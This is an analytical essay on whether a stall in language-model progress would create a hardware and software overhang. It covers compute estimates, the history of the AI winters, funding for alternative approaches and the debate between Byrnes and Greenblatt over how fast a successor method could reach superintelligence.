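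On these figures, a five-year stall would leave an overhang of roughly two years' progress at most. That would be useful to a developer, but on its own it would barely amount to a jump. Anything larger would have to come from the efficiency of the new approach itself. An approach 100 times as efficient as the old one (two orders of magnitude) would add another 1.2 years.

### Software that needs larger training runs

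Software progress may slow by more than half when training budgets stop growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From other research, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

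Much of the difference came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, such as the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Companies got the full benefit only because they were buying far more computing power. During a five-year stall with flat spending, training compute would grow 7.3-fold, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the old rate, so gains of this kind would be much smaller.

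This evidence is inconclusive because the experiments were small. Epoch AI points out that they used at most 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, while the conclusions extend to 10<sup>23</sup>. Epoch AI also notes in its newsletter that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Companies could presumably keep improving their data on a fixed budget. Half the old rate is therefore a plausible assumption, but it could easily be too high or too low.

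The overhang could also be larger than in the worked example if spending rises sharply after the stall and methods developed during the stall give larger gains in larger training runs.

### Computing power that is already spare

Part of the overhang exists even without a stall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half. If OpenAI could have rented every AI chip in the world, its computing power would have grown about seven- to tenfold. On a flat budget, it would take five years of chip improvements to get the same increase.

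Developers could also free up some computing power in their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, synthetic data and models that they never release. A company confident in a new method could shift more of that computing power to one large training run, leaving less for other research.

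This reserve may shrink before a stall begins. Epoch AI gives an example in which two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% after five years. If a stall began then, they would have few chips left to take over from other users, and their further growth would depend on new production.

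### The dispute over chip demand

The worked example assumes that chips keep improving. *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay from August 2023, disputes this for an imposed pause. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, so chipmakers invest less in research and factories. Investment in power supplies and other infrastructure also falls, and fewer people enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in a fixed order, so it may take almost as long after the pause as it would have otherwise. The essay concludes that AI would not quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

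One commenter disagreed and estimated the effect of a three-year pause. If chips became four times as good each year, a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power by the end. An equal improvement in software would raise the total gain to 4,096 times, and doubling spending each year would raise it to about 32,000 times. The commenter expected chipmakers to stay busy, since Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games and people would keep using existing AI models.

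The hardware part of this estimate is far too high. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, a dollar would buy only 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate from 32,000 to about 1,700. Even 32,000 is less dramatic than it sounds. The commenter believed that spending had been tripling each year before the pause. If chips and software had also each been improving fourfold a year, AI would normally have gained a factor of 32,000 in about 2.7 years.

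The evidence better supports the commenter's point about demand. Epoch AI estimates that most AI chips serve purposes other than the leading developers' work, such as recommending videos and advertisements, running open models and generating images. Demand for existing models also far exceeds what the world's chips can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026.

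In a technical plateau, this demand could support chip purchases for some years, since businesses still have many untried uses for current AI. But some of today's spending depends on the expectation that AI will keep improving. Epoch AI notes that investment already consumes most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. If these companies stopped expecting rapid growth, they could meet existing demand with much less investment. The argument that existing demand would sustain chip purchases is even weaker in an AI winter.

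Chips made for other uses may also be less suitable for training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity to run agents kept growing faster during a stall, the overhang would be better suited to running many copies of a new system than to training it. Shulman and Sandberg worried about this kind of overhang.

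### When chips wear out

Chips also fail or become too expensive to run. These losses matter little as long as companies keep buying, because newer chips soon make up most of the total computing power. Suppose the computing power of the chips sold each year was growing 2.5-fold a year before the stall, close to the present rate, and spending then stays flat while computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year. After five years, the world would have about 13 times as much AI computing power as at the start of the stall if every chip kept working, and ten times as much if every chip lasted exactly three years.

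An AI winter would leave better chip designs but a smaller stock of working chips, while a plateau could leave plenty of working chips as well as better designs. If spending fell by 90% and chips lasted three years, the world's AI computing power would be no greater after five years than at the start. If chips also improved half as fast, computing power would fall by more than half. Investors who returned would get more for their money than before the winter, but they would have to order new chips and wait for them.

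### How quickly developers could use an overhang

Even a large stock of chips is useful only to developers who know how to train systems on it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman asks how good a model a GPT-4-sized training run would have produced in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers can skip the smaller runs, and the size of their largest run depends mainly on their chips. If it would have been much worse, they first have to learn from a series of smaller runs.

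Stein-Perlman believes that a training run with 10<sup>28</sup> calculations would go better if the developer had completed one with 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, but doesn't know how much better. Some evidence for this comes from Alex Paino, whom Epoch AI cites and who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Paino has described many ideas that work well in small tests but fail in large ones.

The need to learn would slow a jump, but it might not prevent one. Suppose a stall leaves enough computing power for a run 100 times as large as any before, and engineers approach it in two tenfold steps of six months each. They would get there in a year, while the same increase would have taken nearly three years at the pre-stall rate of fivefold a year. *Against argument from overhang risk* suggests that only if developers use an overhang within months, or a year at most, do safety researchers lose much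 of the time they would otherwise have had. The example is at that limit, so whether they lose much time depends heavily on how long each step takes.

Progress in AI also helps further progress, because better systems bring in revenue, attract investors and skilled staff, speed up research and produce useful data. Companies would miss out on some of these benefits during a stall, so Stein-Perlman thinks complete catch-up is even less realistic than the need for practice alone would suggest.

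These difficulties are probably smallest in a technical plateau. Companies that kept training large models would keep their engineers and learn to manage more chips, even if the models were disappointing. In an AI winter, many of those engineers would leave. A legal cap on the size of training runs would stop engineers from practising on larger ones, even if they stayed and their employers bought more chips.

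Stein-Perlman points out that a limit on training compute creates an overhang only if somebody can later evade it or if it ends suddenly. A government might let it expire, repeal it after a rival country made a surprising advance, or lose a court case over it. A cap that rises gradually avoids much of this problem, because developers use the accumulated computing power a little at a time. The history of other technologies can help estimate how fast AI would catch up after a cap ended.

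### A model in which a pause backfires

The worked example adds up the resources that accumulate during a stall. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a 2023 post, considers how the mix of those resources would affect the speed of takeoff. It uses the same three factors: spending, hardware per dollar and software efficiency. The post calls the unused potential in each an overhang. This use of the word is broader than usual because it includes money nobody has invested yet and improvements nobody has discovered.

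In the model, takeoff begins when the three factors together reach a fixed level of capability, so if one factor has contributed more by then, the others have contributed less. Suppose that by the start of takeoff, companies have spent 100 times as much on training as they otherwise would have. Hardware and software together have then contributed two orders of magnitude less, and developers can still gain those two orders of magnitude during takeoff.

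The exchange matters because the factors improve at different speeds. Building a supercomputer takes more than a year, but AI researchers could improve software much faster. Software also has the largest remaining potential in the model. If more of that potential remains when takeoff begins, AI's peak rate of improvement is higher.

Spending more on training also lets a developer run more copies of the resulting model. If spending on training rises 100-fold, the developer trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Assuming that training takes as long as before, the new, larger supercomputer can run ten times as many copies of the new model as the previous supercomputer could run of the old one. Because the copies think alike, 100 times as many are assumed to produce only ten times as much research. Under these assumptions, the rate of software progress grows with the fourth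 root of spending, so 10,000 times the spending makes progress ten times as fast.

The post compares a baseline with a case in which companies use up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff. Peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. If the number of AI copies has no effect, it rises only from 25.5 to 28, so nearly all of the increase comes from the extra AI researchers rather than the additional software potential. A speed of 52 orders a year means a tenfold improvement every week, but this is not a forecast. The post describes its figures as illustrative, and several values are arbitrary, including a hundredfold rise in the basic rate of progress once takeoff begins.

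A pause could have a similar effect if it held back software while spending and chips kept growing. AI would then reach the takeoff level with more computing power and less efficient software, leaving AI researchers many easy improvements to find. The post concludes that work on software efficiency, including by developers of open models, might make takeoff slower.

This reasoning applies better to an imposed pause on software research than to a technical plateau. In a plateau, researchers have looked for better software and found little, so the easy improvements to the current approach may be gone. A new paradigm could make new easy improvements available, but the model can't represent this because it fixes the total potential of software from the start.

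The post finds that spending more now makes no difference to peak speed if takeoff is a long way off, because companies will probably have reached their maximum spending by then anyway. A commenter objected that the investment overhang isn't fixed, because the world's spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. Increasing training budgets quickly gives the overhang less time to grow, which could reduce the peak speed. Another commenter noted that the model describes how fast takeoff could go if nobody controlled it, and that people who did control it could choose to go far more slowly.

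## Who would pay for a new approach

Spare chips raise capability only if someone pays researchers to find a better way to use them. The argument's third premise is that a stall would lead wealthy investors and governments to fund this research.

### Why a stall would change investors' choices

As long as more money reliably produces better language models, other approaches look like a worse investment. Suppose an investor expects $1 billion spent on scaling language models to return $1.5 billion. The same sum spent on a new approach has a 6% chance of returning $20 billion and otherwise returns nothing, so its expected return is $1.2 billion. A safe investment outside AI returns $1.1 billion. An investor who cares only about expected returns chooses scaling. If language models stall and the return from scaling drops to $0.9 billion, the new approach becomes the best choice, even though its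 expected return is still $1.2 billion.

But a stall may also make investors doubt AI in general. If they lower the new approach's chance of success from 6% to 5%, its expected return falls to $1 billion, and the safe investment becomes the best choice. The premise therefore holds only if investors lose much more confidence in language models than in other kinds of AI.

A stall could also free researchers for other work. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, found that one paper at a leading AI conference mentioned large language models in its title in 2022, and 264 did in 2025. Some of the researchers who wrote them would presumably change subject if work on language models stopped producing results.

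Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, so no stall occurs. Under "realism", investment shrinks slowly, language models become one tool among many, and new ideas take over research. Under "disillusionment", expectations collapse and research funding dries up. A stall followed by a later jump fits realism best, because money and researchers are still available when enthusiasm for language models fades. Senator considers a slow deflation most likely for language models, but the AI boom of the 1980s ended in disillusionment.

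### The cuts of the 1970s

The two AI winters are usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Before the first, leading researchers had promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations.

Funders lost patience with AI in stages. American agencies largely stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government then stopped funding AI research at most universities. Most American funding for AI came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and Congress had restricted the department to research with a direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a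 Revolution* (1999), the Lighthill report and a similar American study led DARPA to move money from robotics to research with specific military goals. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year.

How much the field as a whole lost is uncertain. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the main American AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suspects that the cuts mainly hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members went on to shape the field's memory of the period. Even the Lighthill report was commissioned by the council to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh. Membership is a poor measure of funding, but its growth makes it hard to describe the 1970s as a general collapse.

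Governments began spending large sums on AI again in the early 1980s, mainly because they feared falling behind other countries. This was about a decade after the cuts in Britain and the United States. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that used many processors at once and reasoned by formal logic. The project spent about ¥57 billion ($320 million) by 1994. Edward Feigenbaum, a professor at Stanford, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television manufacturing. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program, committing $1 billion over ten years. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and several European countries began a joint programme.

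Most of this money did not go to a new paradigm. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the American programme assumed existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved, so the United States was paying to scale up the dominant approach after a period of disappointment. Japan fits the premise better, because its trade ministry had decided to stop copying Western computers and chose a different design. A country that is behind has more reason to take such a risk, because it is unlikely to win with the leader's methods. In a future stall, this reasoning could appeal to any government whose companies trail the leading ones.

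### The bust of the late 1980s

The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in expert systems. But the programs gave unreliable answers outside their narrow subjects, and keeping their rules up to date was expensive. By 1989 Digital Equipment employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

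Private money left AI first, when the market for LISP machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose computers had caught up with them. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle project at the end of that year. Yet total federal funding for AI research rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Government budgets change slowly, so public programmes may keep some research going for a year or two after investors leave. DARPA later shifted its attention from AI to high-performance computing for science.

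By Haigh's account, the slump that followed lasted two decades, much longer than the usual dates suggest. Start-ups could no longer raise money, and researchers found grants harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and recent PhDs. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

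During these years a few funders paid for the methods that later replaced expert systems. IBM had begun research on statistical speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted a new market for its large computers. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs developed neural networks that read handwritten digits, and a maker of cheque-reading machines adopted them in 1996. IBM and Bell Labs each had a specific use in mind, so neither had to believe that AI in general would succeed.

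Canada supported neural network research with fewer immediate uses in view. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and a Canadian government research council began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's work in the late 1980s, when most researchers doubted it (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on how brains and machines learn, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared computing's highest award with Hinton. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

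Technology companies began to spend heavily on neural networks only after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, 25 years after the LISP machine market collapsed. IBM, Bell Labs and CIFAR had all backed their chosen methods before or around the time of the bust, so the winter did not start the search for alternatives. Small funders kept the research going until it worked and large ones invested. This history is compatible with the argument, because finding a new approach may be cheap and only scaling it up may require great wealth. But it gives little reason to expect a stall to trigger a rush of money into unproven ideas.

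The winter may still have helped by making researchers more willing to try something else. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. Researchers worked on insect-like robots, programs that imitated evolution, and reasoning with probabilities. About a dozen specialised conferences grew up in a field that two general ones had dominated. Neural networks, which computer scientists of the late 1970s had regarded as discredited, seemed new and exciting by the mid-1990s.

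### Money already behind alternatives

Investors are now paying for alternatives while language models are still improving. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Sutskever sees diminishing returns in today's models and wants a completely different approach. He mainly objects that language models excel at particular tasks but fail when the setting changes, and he favours a way of learning closer to the brain's.

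智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) traces SSI's funding. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and other investors put in $1 billion in September 2024. By July 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion, although it had no revenue and only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. The chipmaker Nvidia then agreed to invest an undisclosed amount, which Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported was $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

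Nvidia had a commercial motive too. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the investment turned it into an Nvidia customer. A chipmaker can profit from any approach that needs a lot of computing power. If chip orders for language models fell, Nvidia would have even more reason to pay for alternatives, as long as it still had money to spare.

SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell how far its approach departs from language models. The company had planned to release no products before superintelligence, but in August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might soon present a product. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) describes the aim as overcoming existing models' memory limits so that they can adapt to each user in real time. This sounds closely related to language models rather than completely different from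 them.

Other well-known researchers have made similar bets. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

Governments also fund other approaches. In 2022 DARPA started a programme that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which dominated early AI. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is trying to build systems that learn from small amounts of data. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, included research on computers modelled on the brain. None of these efforts began in response to a stall in language models.

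These sums are small compared with spending on the current approach. SSI's $7 billion, spread over two years, is less than half of 1% of the nearly $1 trillion now spent each year on AI chips and data centres. But it is more than all companies together invested in expert systems in 1985, even after adjusting for inflation. The early search for ideas is therefore better funded than it was before the last AI winter.

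### What a stall would add to the search

If alternatives already have funding, a stall can only increase or reduce it. In an illustrative case, present funding gives a 5% chance each year of finding a successor to language models, and four times as much money doubles that chance. Over a five-year stall, the chance of success would be 23% with present funding and 41% with four times as much. If a crash removed three-quarters of the funding and so halved the yearly chance, the five-year chance would be 12%. A stall could therefore help or hinder the search, and researchers could find a successor even if nobody spends more.

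An early search also affects how large an overhang can build up. If researchers found a successor to language models before those models stopped improving, there might be no stall. If they found it a year into a stall, only a year's worth of chips and knowledge would have accumulated. The large overhang the argument describes requires several years without success. By then, investors would have watched well-funded teams fail repeatedly, and some would probably doubt that more money would help.

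### Cheap chips after a crash

Some people worry that a financial crash would help the search for a new approach, even though most of the money had gone. If customers left or companies stopped training new models, data centres would have more chips than they could use. Their owners would already have paid for the buildings and equipment, so they would earn more by renting out the chips at any price above the running costs than by leaving them idle. If an hour on a chip cost $2 to rent before the crash and $0.50 to run, the rent could fall by up to three-quarters, and a research team could run up to four times as many experiments on the same budget. The low rents would last as long as the chips did, perhaps three years or a little more.

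Researchers' own priorities might change too. Many would conclude that training ever larger language models on internet text was a dead end. With less pressure from managers and investors to release products, they could follow their curiosity, and some might discover designs that needed far less data or computing power. The variety of AI research in the 1990s somewhat supports this idea.

Cheap chips and plentiful money are unlikely to come together. In a technical plateau, customers would keep using existing models, so chip rents would stay fairly high. In a crash, rents would fall because customers and investors had left. The lower rents would most benefit funders whose wealth did not depend on AI, such as governments, rich individuals and companies with profits from other businesses.

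Funders of a new approach might not need to spend much at first. Senator cites an estimate that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Even a 90% fall would leave about $25 billion a year, enough for many small research teams. But scaling a promising method to the size that Epoch AI projects for the largest models of 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars, so somebody would first have to show results good enough to bring the large investors back.

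The previous AI bust left behind little useful hardware. LISP machines suited the software of the 1980s and soon became obsolete. The researchers who developed statistical methods benefited instead from the falling price of ordinary computers. Today's AI chips would probably be more useful to a new approach, unless it had little in common with language models.

### Whether money and people would return

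Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that the hype around a technology would fully return after a legal ban. New technologies are often unprofitable at first and depend on people's hopes for them. If those hopes fade, venture capital can quickly move elsewhere, though Heninger thinks it might also return quickly once the ban ends. Talent leaves more slowly, as students choose other subjects and experienced researchers change careers, and employers need longer to win it back.

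After a ban, investors might fear another one. They would also have reason to be cautious after a crash in which they had lost a lot of money. In the 1990s, AI's reputation was so poor that some researchers continued their work under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

A crash today might drive more researchers out of the field than the last one did. Universities change slowly, and Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left for other fields in large numbers in the 1990s. But many leading researchers have since moved from universities to companies, partly because academic laboratories can't afford the necessary computing power. In a crash, these researchers may lose their jobs and their access to chips within months, while a professor with a permanent post can spend a decade on an unfashionable idea.

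### Companies that might outlast a crash

The leading companies could also continue the search themselves. OpenAI and DeepMind set out to build AI with general human abilities, and a funding crisis would not necessarily change that aim. They could cut back on training and research, keep selling their existing models and wait for investors to return. Cheaper chips would help, because computing power is their largest cost. If they survived, a crash might delay general AI by some years without ending the attempt to build it.

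If Anyone Builds It's *But won't we run out of data* gives a further reason to expect this. It argues that earlier winters occurred because governments paid for AI and grew tired of poor results, whereas private investors and customers pay for it now. This overstates the contrast, because private companies also invested heavily in expert systems, and their withdrawal was a large part of the second winter. The stronger point is that demand for language models has kept growing, whereas many buyers of expert systems found them more trouble than they were worth. ChatGPT brought in $3.7 billion in 2024, and AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold since.

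Companies would not necessarily spend revenue from existing models on research into a new approach. Venture investors often provide money in stages and can withhold later payments. A company that had signed long contracts for computing power before the crash would still have to pay the old prices. Competition would also lower the price of existing models if companies could no longer distinguish themselves with better ones. Speculative research would be an obvious thing to cut under such pressure.

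A project can survive for decades without reaching its goal. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in the 1980s to give computers the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. When the industry consortium that paid for it began to break up in 1994, a private company took over the work, and Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules. It never became the general reasoning system Lenat had hoped for. An AI company could likewise survive an AI winter without finding a successor to language models. If it kept its engineers and data centres, it could still buy or copy a method someone else discovered.

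## Whether a new approach would bring a sudden jump

If someone finds a successor to language models, Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow almost at once, Ryan Greenblatt expects fast progress with some warning, and Alexander expects no jump. They disagree mostly about how good the new method will be when people first notice it and how much hardware it will need by then.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

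*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario in which a small team builds an AI system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or even days ("foom"), using very little computing power. Most AI safety researchers consider this scenario very unlikely or already refuted.

Byrnes assumes, without arguing for it in the essay, that language models will never become superintelligent, no matter how much companies train them or what tools they add. For example, he says they can't plan a company, found it and grow its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. People can do this, so some learning method makes it possible, and he thinks language models use the wrong one.

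The human brain is his evidence that a better method exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The instructions for building it have to fit in the small human genome. Evolution also changed the design little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple, undiscovered method of learning exists that is far more powerful than today's. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex, but they contradict one another, and no simulation of them has a practical use.

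Even if he is right, the brain shows that such a method exists but gives little indication of how hard it is to find. A commenter on the essay also cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning researchers have already worked out much of how the cortex works. If so, the brain is weaker evidence for a large undiscovered idea.

Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and train it from scratch. Training would take about a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. At the price another commenter gave in 2025 ($200,000 for 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations), that would cost about $13,000. Byrnes bases this guess on his opinions about which computations the brain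 performs. One reader objected that the brain's advantage comes from the enormous number of connections between its cells, which a single card cannot come close to matching.

The last step is the most unusual. Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, such as helping with research or opening up a large market, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate it from superintelligence, which is at most three years for ten researchers. In *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Huge numbers of AI researchers do most of that work at the same time and would duplicate much of one another's effort, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, though no plausible correction would bring them close together.

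Byrnes expects the step to take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds within the same week. He thinks a run from random settings to adult human ability would take a couple of weeks, because a computer can go through experience more than 100 times as fast as a person.

Many people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will have to improve itself. Byrnes does not, and he explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

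rate of improvement = effort devoted to improving AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

In *AI 2027*, AI research is hard and keeps getting harder, but research effort grows faster than the difficulty because AI systems do the work. Byrnes expects the research to be easy once researchers have the right method, so a small human team would be enough. He thinks that by the time the AI is good at AI research, it will be good at everything else too, and further self-improvement will only shorten an already short period.

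### Why imitation makes language models useful early

A language model that learns to predict human text acquires knowledge that took people centuries to discover, without having to rediscover it. A model that imitates programmers only moderately well can already write some useful code. But imitation has a limit, because human text doesn't contain knowledge that no one has discovered yet.

Byrnes expects the new method to learn differently from language models. Someone who doesn't understand a sentence will usually ask what it means, whereas a language model in training becomes more likely to produce that sentence in a similar context. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, which a language model trained on text without any grammar would not do.

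Byrnes prefers to compare it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. AlphaZero began with random moves and had to work its way up to human level. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop a brain-like system between human ability and superintelligence would also have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do useful intellectual work. On this view, most of the research comes before anyone outside the field has a reason to care.

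Language models make this late appearance more likely, because a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. If, on some scale, superintelligence is 100, language models have stalled at 60, and a new method starts at zero and improves by ten points a month, the new method will take ten months to reach superintelligence but will be the best available AI only for the last four. If language models had stalled at 90, it would lead for only one month. That would give less warning, although the jump in the best available AI would also be smaller, at 10 points instead of 40.

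Since 2024, companies have added a great deal of reinforcement learning to the training of language models, but *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation still limits them. In a made-up example, a random program has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of completing a task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The first step is about 322 doublings and the second is about ten. The second step makes the model useful in practice, but on this measure nearly all of its ability comes from imitation.

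The number of doublings may be the wrong measure. One commenter suggested that imitation supplies mostly facts, while reinforcement learning changes a few general habits of reasoning that matter far more. The experimental evidence is mixed. Byrnes cites one experiment in which models without reinforcement learning could usually solve the same problems as models with it if they had about 1,000 attempts. In another, they failed no matter how many attempts they had. He warns that such studies use older, openly available models.

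This matters for Byrnes's first step because language models may need no successor if reinforcement learning can take them far beyond human knowledge, as it took AlphaZero beyond human knowledge of Go. Byrnes considers it an open question whether reinforcement learning can do this for language models, but he had not seen it demonstrated when he wrote.

### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that AI has plenty of room to improve beyond human level and that a major paradigm shift might speed up progress. But he expects researchers to have a weaker version of the new method before the complete one.

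The weaker version would use computing power inefficiently, so it would first become useful on a very large cluster. Greenblatt expects somebody to use such a cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Governments and other companies would then have at least some chance to notice.

A simple idea can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to get from the first versions to the present ones. The brain seems to him far more complicated than a language model. Another commenter supposed that the brain relies on 20 innovations. Because evolution works by small improvements, each was probably useful on its own, so researchers who had found only some of them might have an AI that was extremely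 expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker. A third participant answered that, unlike evolution, someone who copies a finished machine piece by piece, such as a steam engine, may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation or with language models. People learn less by imitation than language models do, partly because they see much less text. A brain-like system might do better if its developers modified it and used 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it to imitate the best available data. Early versions would then be useful sooner, and progress through the human range would be smoother.

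Byrnes had challenged his critics to name an obstacle that would slow the new method down after it became impressive but before it became superintelligent. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. A lifetime takes an estimated 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so the early version would need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 15 times as many as training GPT-4 took. Researchers would then need a little over six years to match the brain's efficiency if they made the method three times as efficient every year, or three years if they made it ten times as efficient every year.

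Greenblatt still expects rapid progress once AI research is fully automated. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, his median estimate for the first year after full automation is six orders of magnitude of effective compute, equal to about five years of overall progress at the normal rate. By the end of that year, AI systems would be far better than the best human researchers, and a company could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, each thinking 200 times as fast as a person. This implies a takeoff lasting between several months and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Automated research would cause this jump whether or not a stall came first.

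### The Go calculation

Byrnes wrote that it takes a lot of work to bring AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little extra work to make it strongly superhuman. Greenblatt later tried to measure how much extra work it takes.

Greenblatt measures ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far someone is from the average. If ability follows a bell curve, a player one standard deviation above the median is better than about 84% of players, and a player two above is better than about 98%. The best of 100,000 to a million Go players is about 4.5 standard deviations above the median. He places a skilled player at 2 and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, which is 5.5 above the skilled player and 3 above the best human.

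For the returns to computing power, he looked at AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that also taught itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations while its total training compute grew 2.7-fold, which suggests more than four standard deviations for each tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowers this to between two and four, because comparing different moments of a single run can make progress look faster than it is. The necessary increase in compute is then

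increase in compute = 10<sup>gap ÷ gain per tenfold increase</sup>

If each tenfold increase brings a gain of four standard deviations, the result is 10<sup>5.5 ÷ 4</sup>, or about 24, compared with about 560 for a gain of two. Greenblatt's range of 30 to 300 corresponds to gains of about 3.7 and 2.2. He comments that this is very small in some ways, but also not that small.

For AI in general, he expects a lower return of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans, though his estimate is very uncertain. GPT-4 had roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations higher on five exams that people take. OpenAI's first reasoning models each used perhaps ten times the compute of the previous model and scored about one standard deviation higher on programming and mathematics contests.

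The last column of the table converts each increase into years, using Greenblatt's estimate that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year without further acceleration.

| Gain per tenfold increase (standard deviations) | Increase from skilled human to strongly superhuman | Years at 15-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24× | 1.2 |
| 2 | 560× | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 38,000× | 3.9 |

These times apply only if the first system at skilled human level already uses nearly all the computing power its developer can get. Byrnes expects researchers to work with about ten high-end chips. A 300-fold increase would then take 3,000 chips, which any large AI company could supply immediately. The calculation therefore supports Greenblatt if the new method first succeeds on a huge cluster, but if it first succeeds on a small one, the need for more chips would hardly slow the takeoff Byrnes describes.

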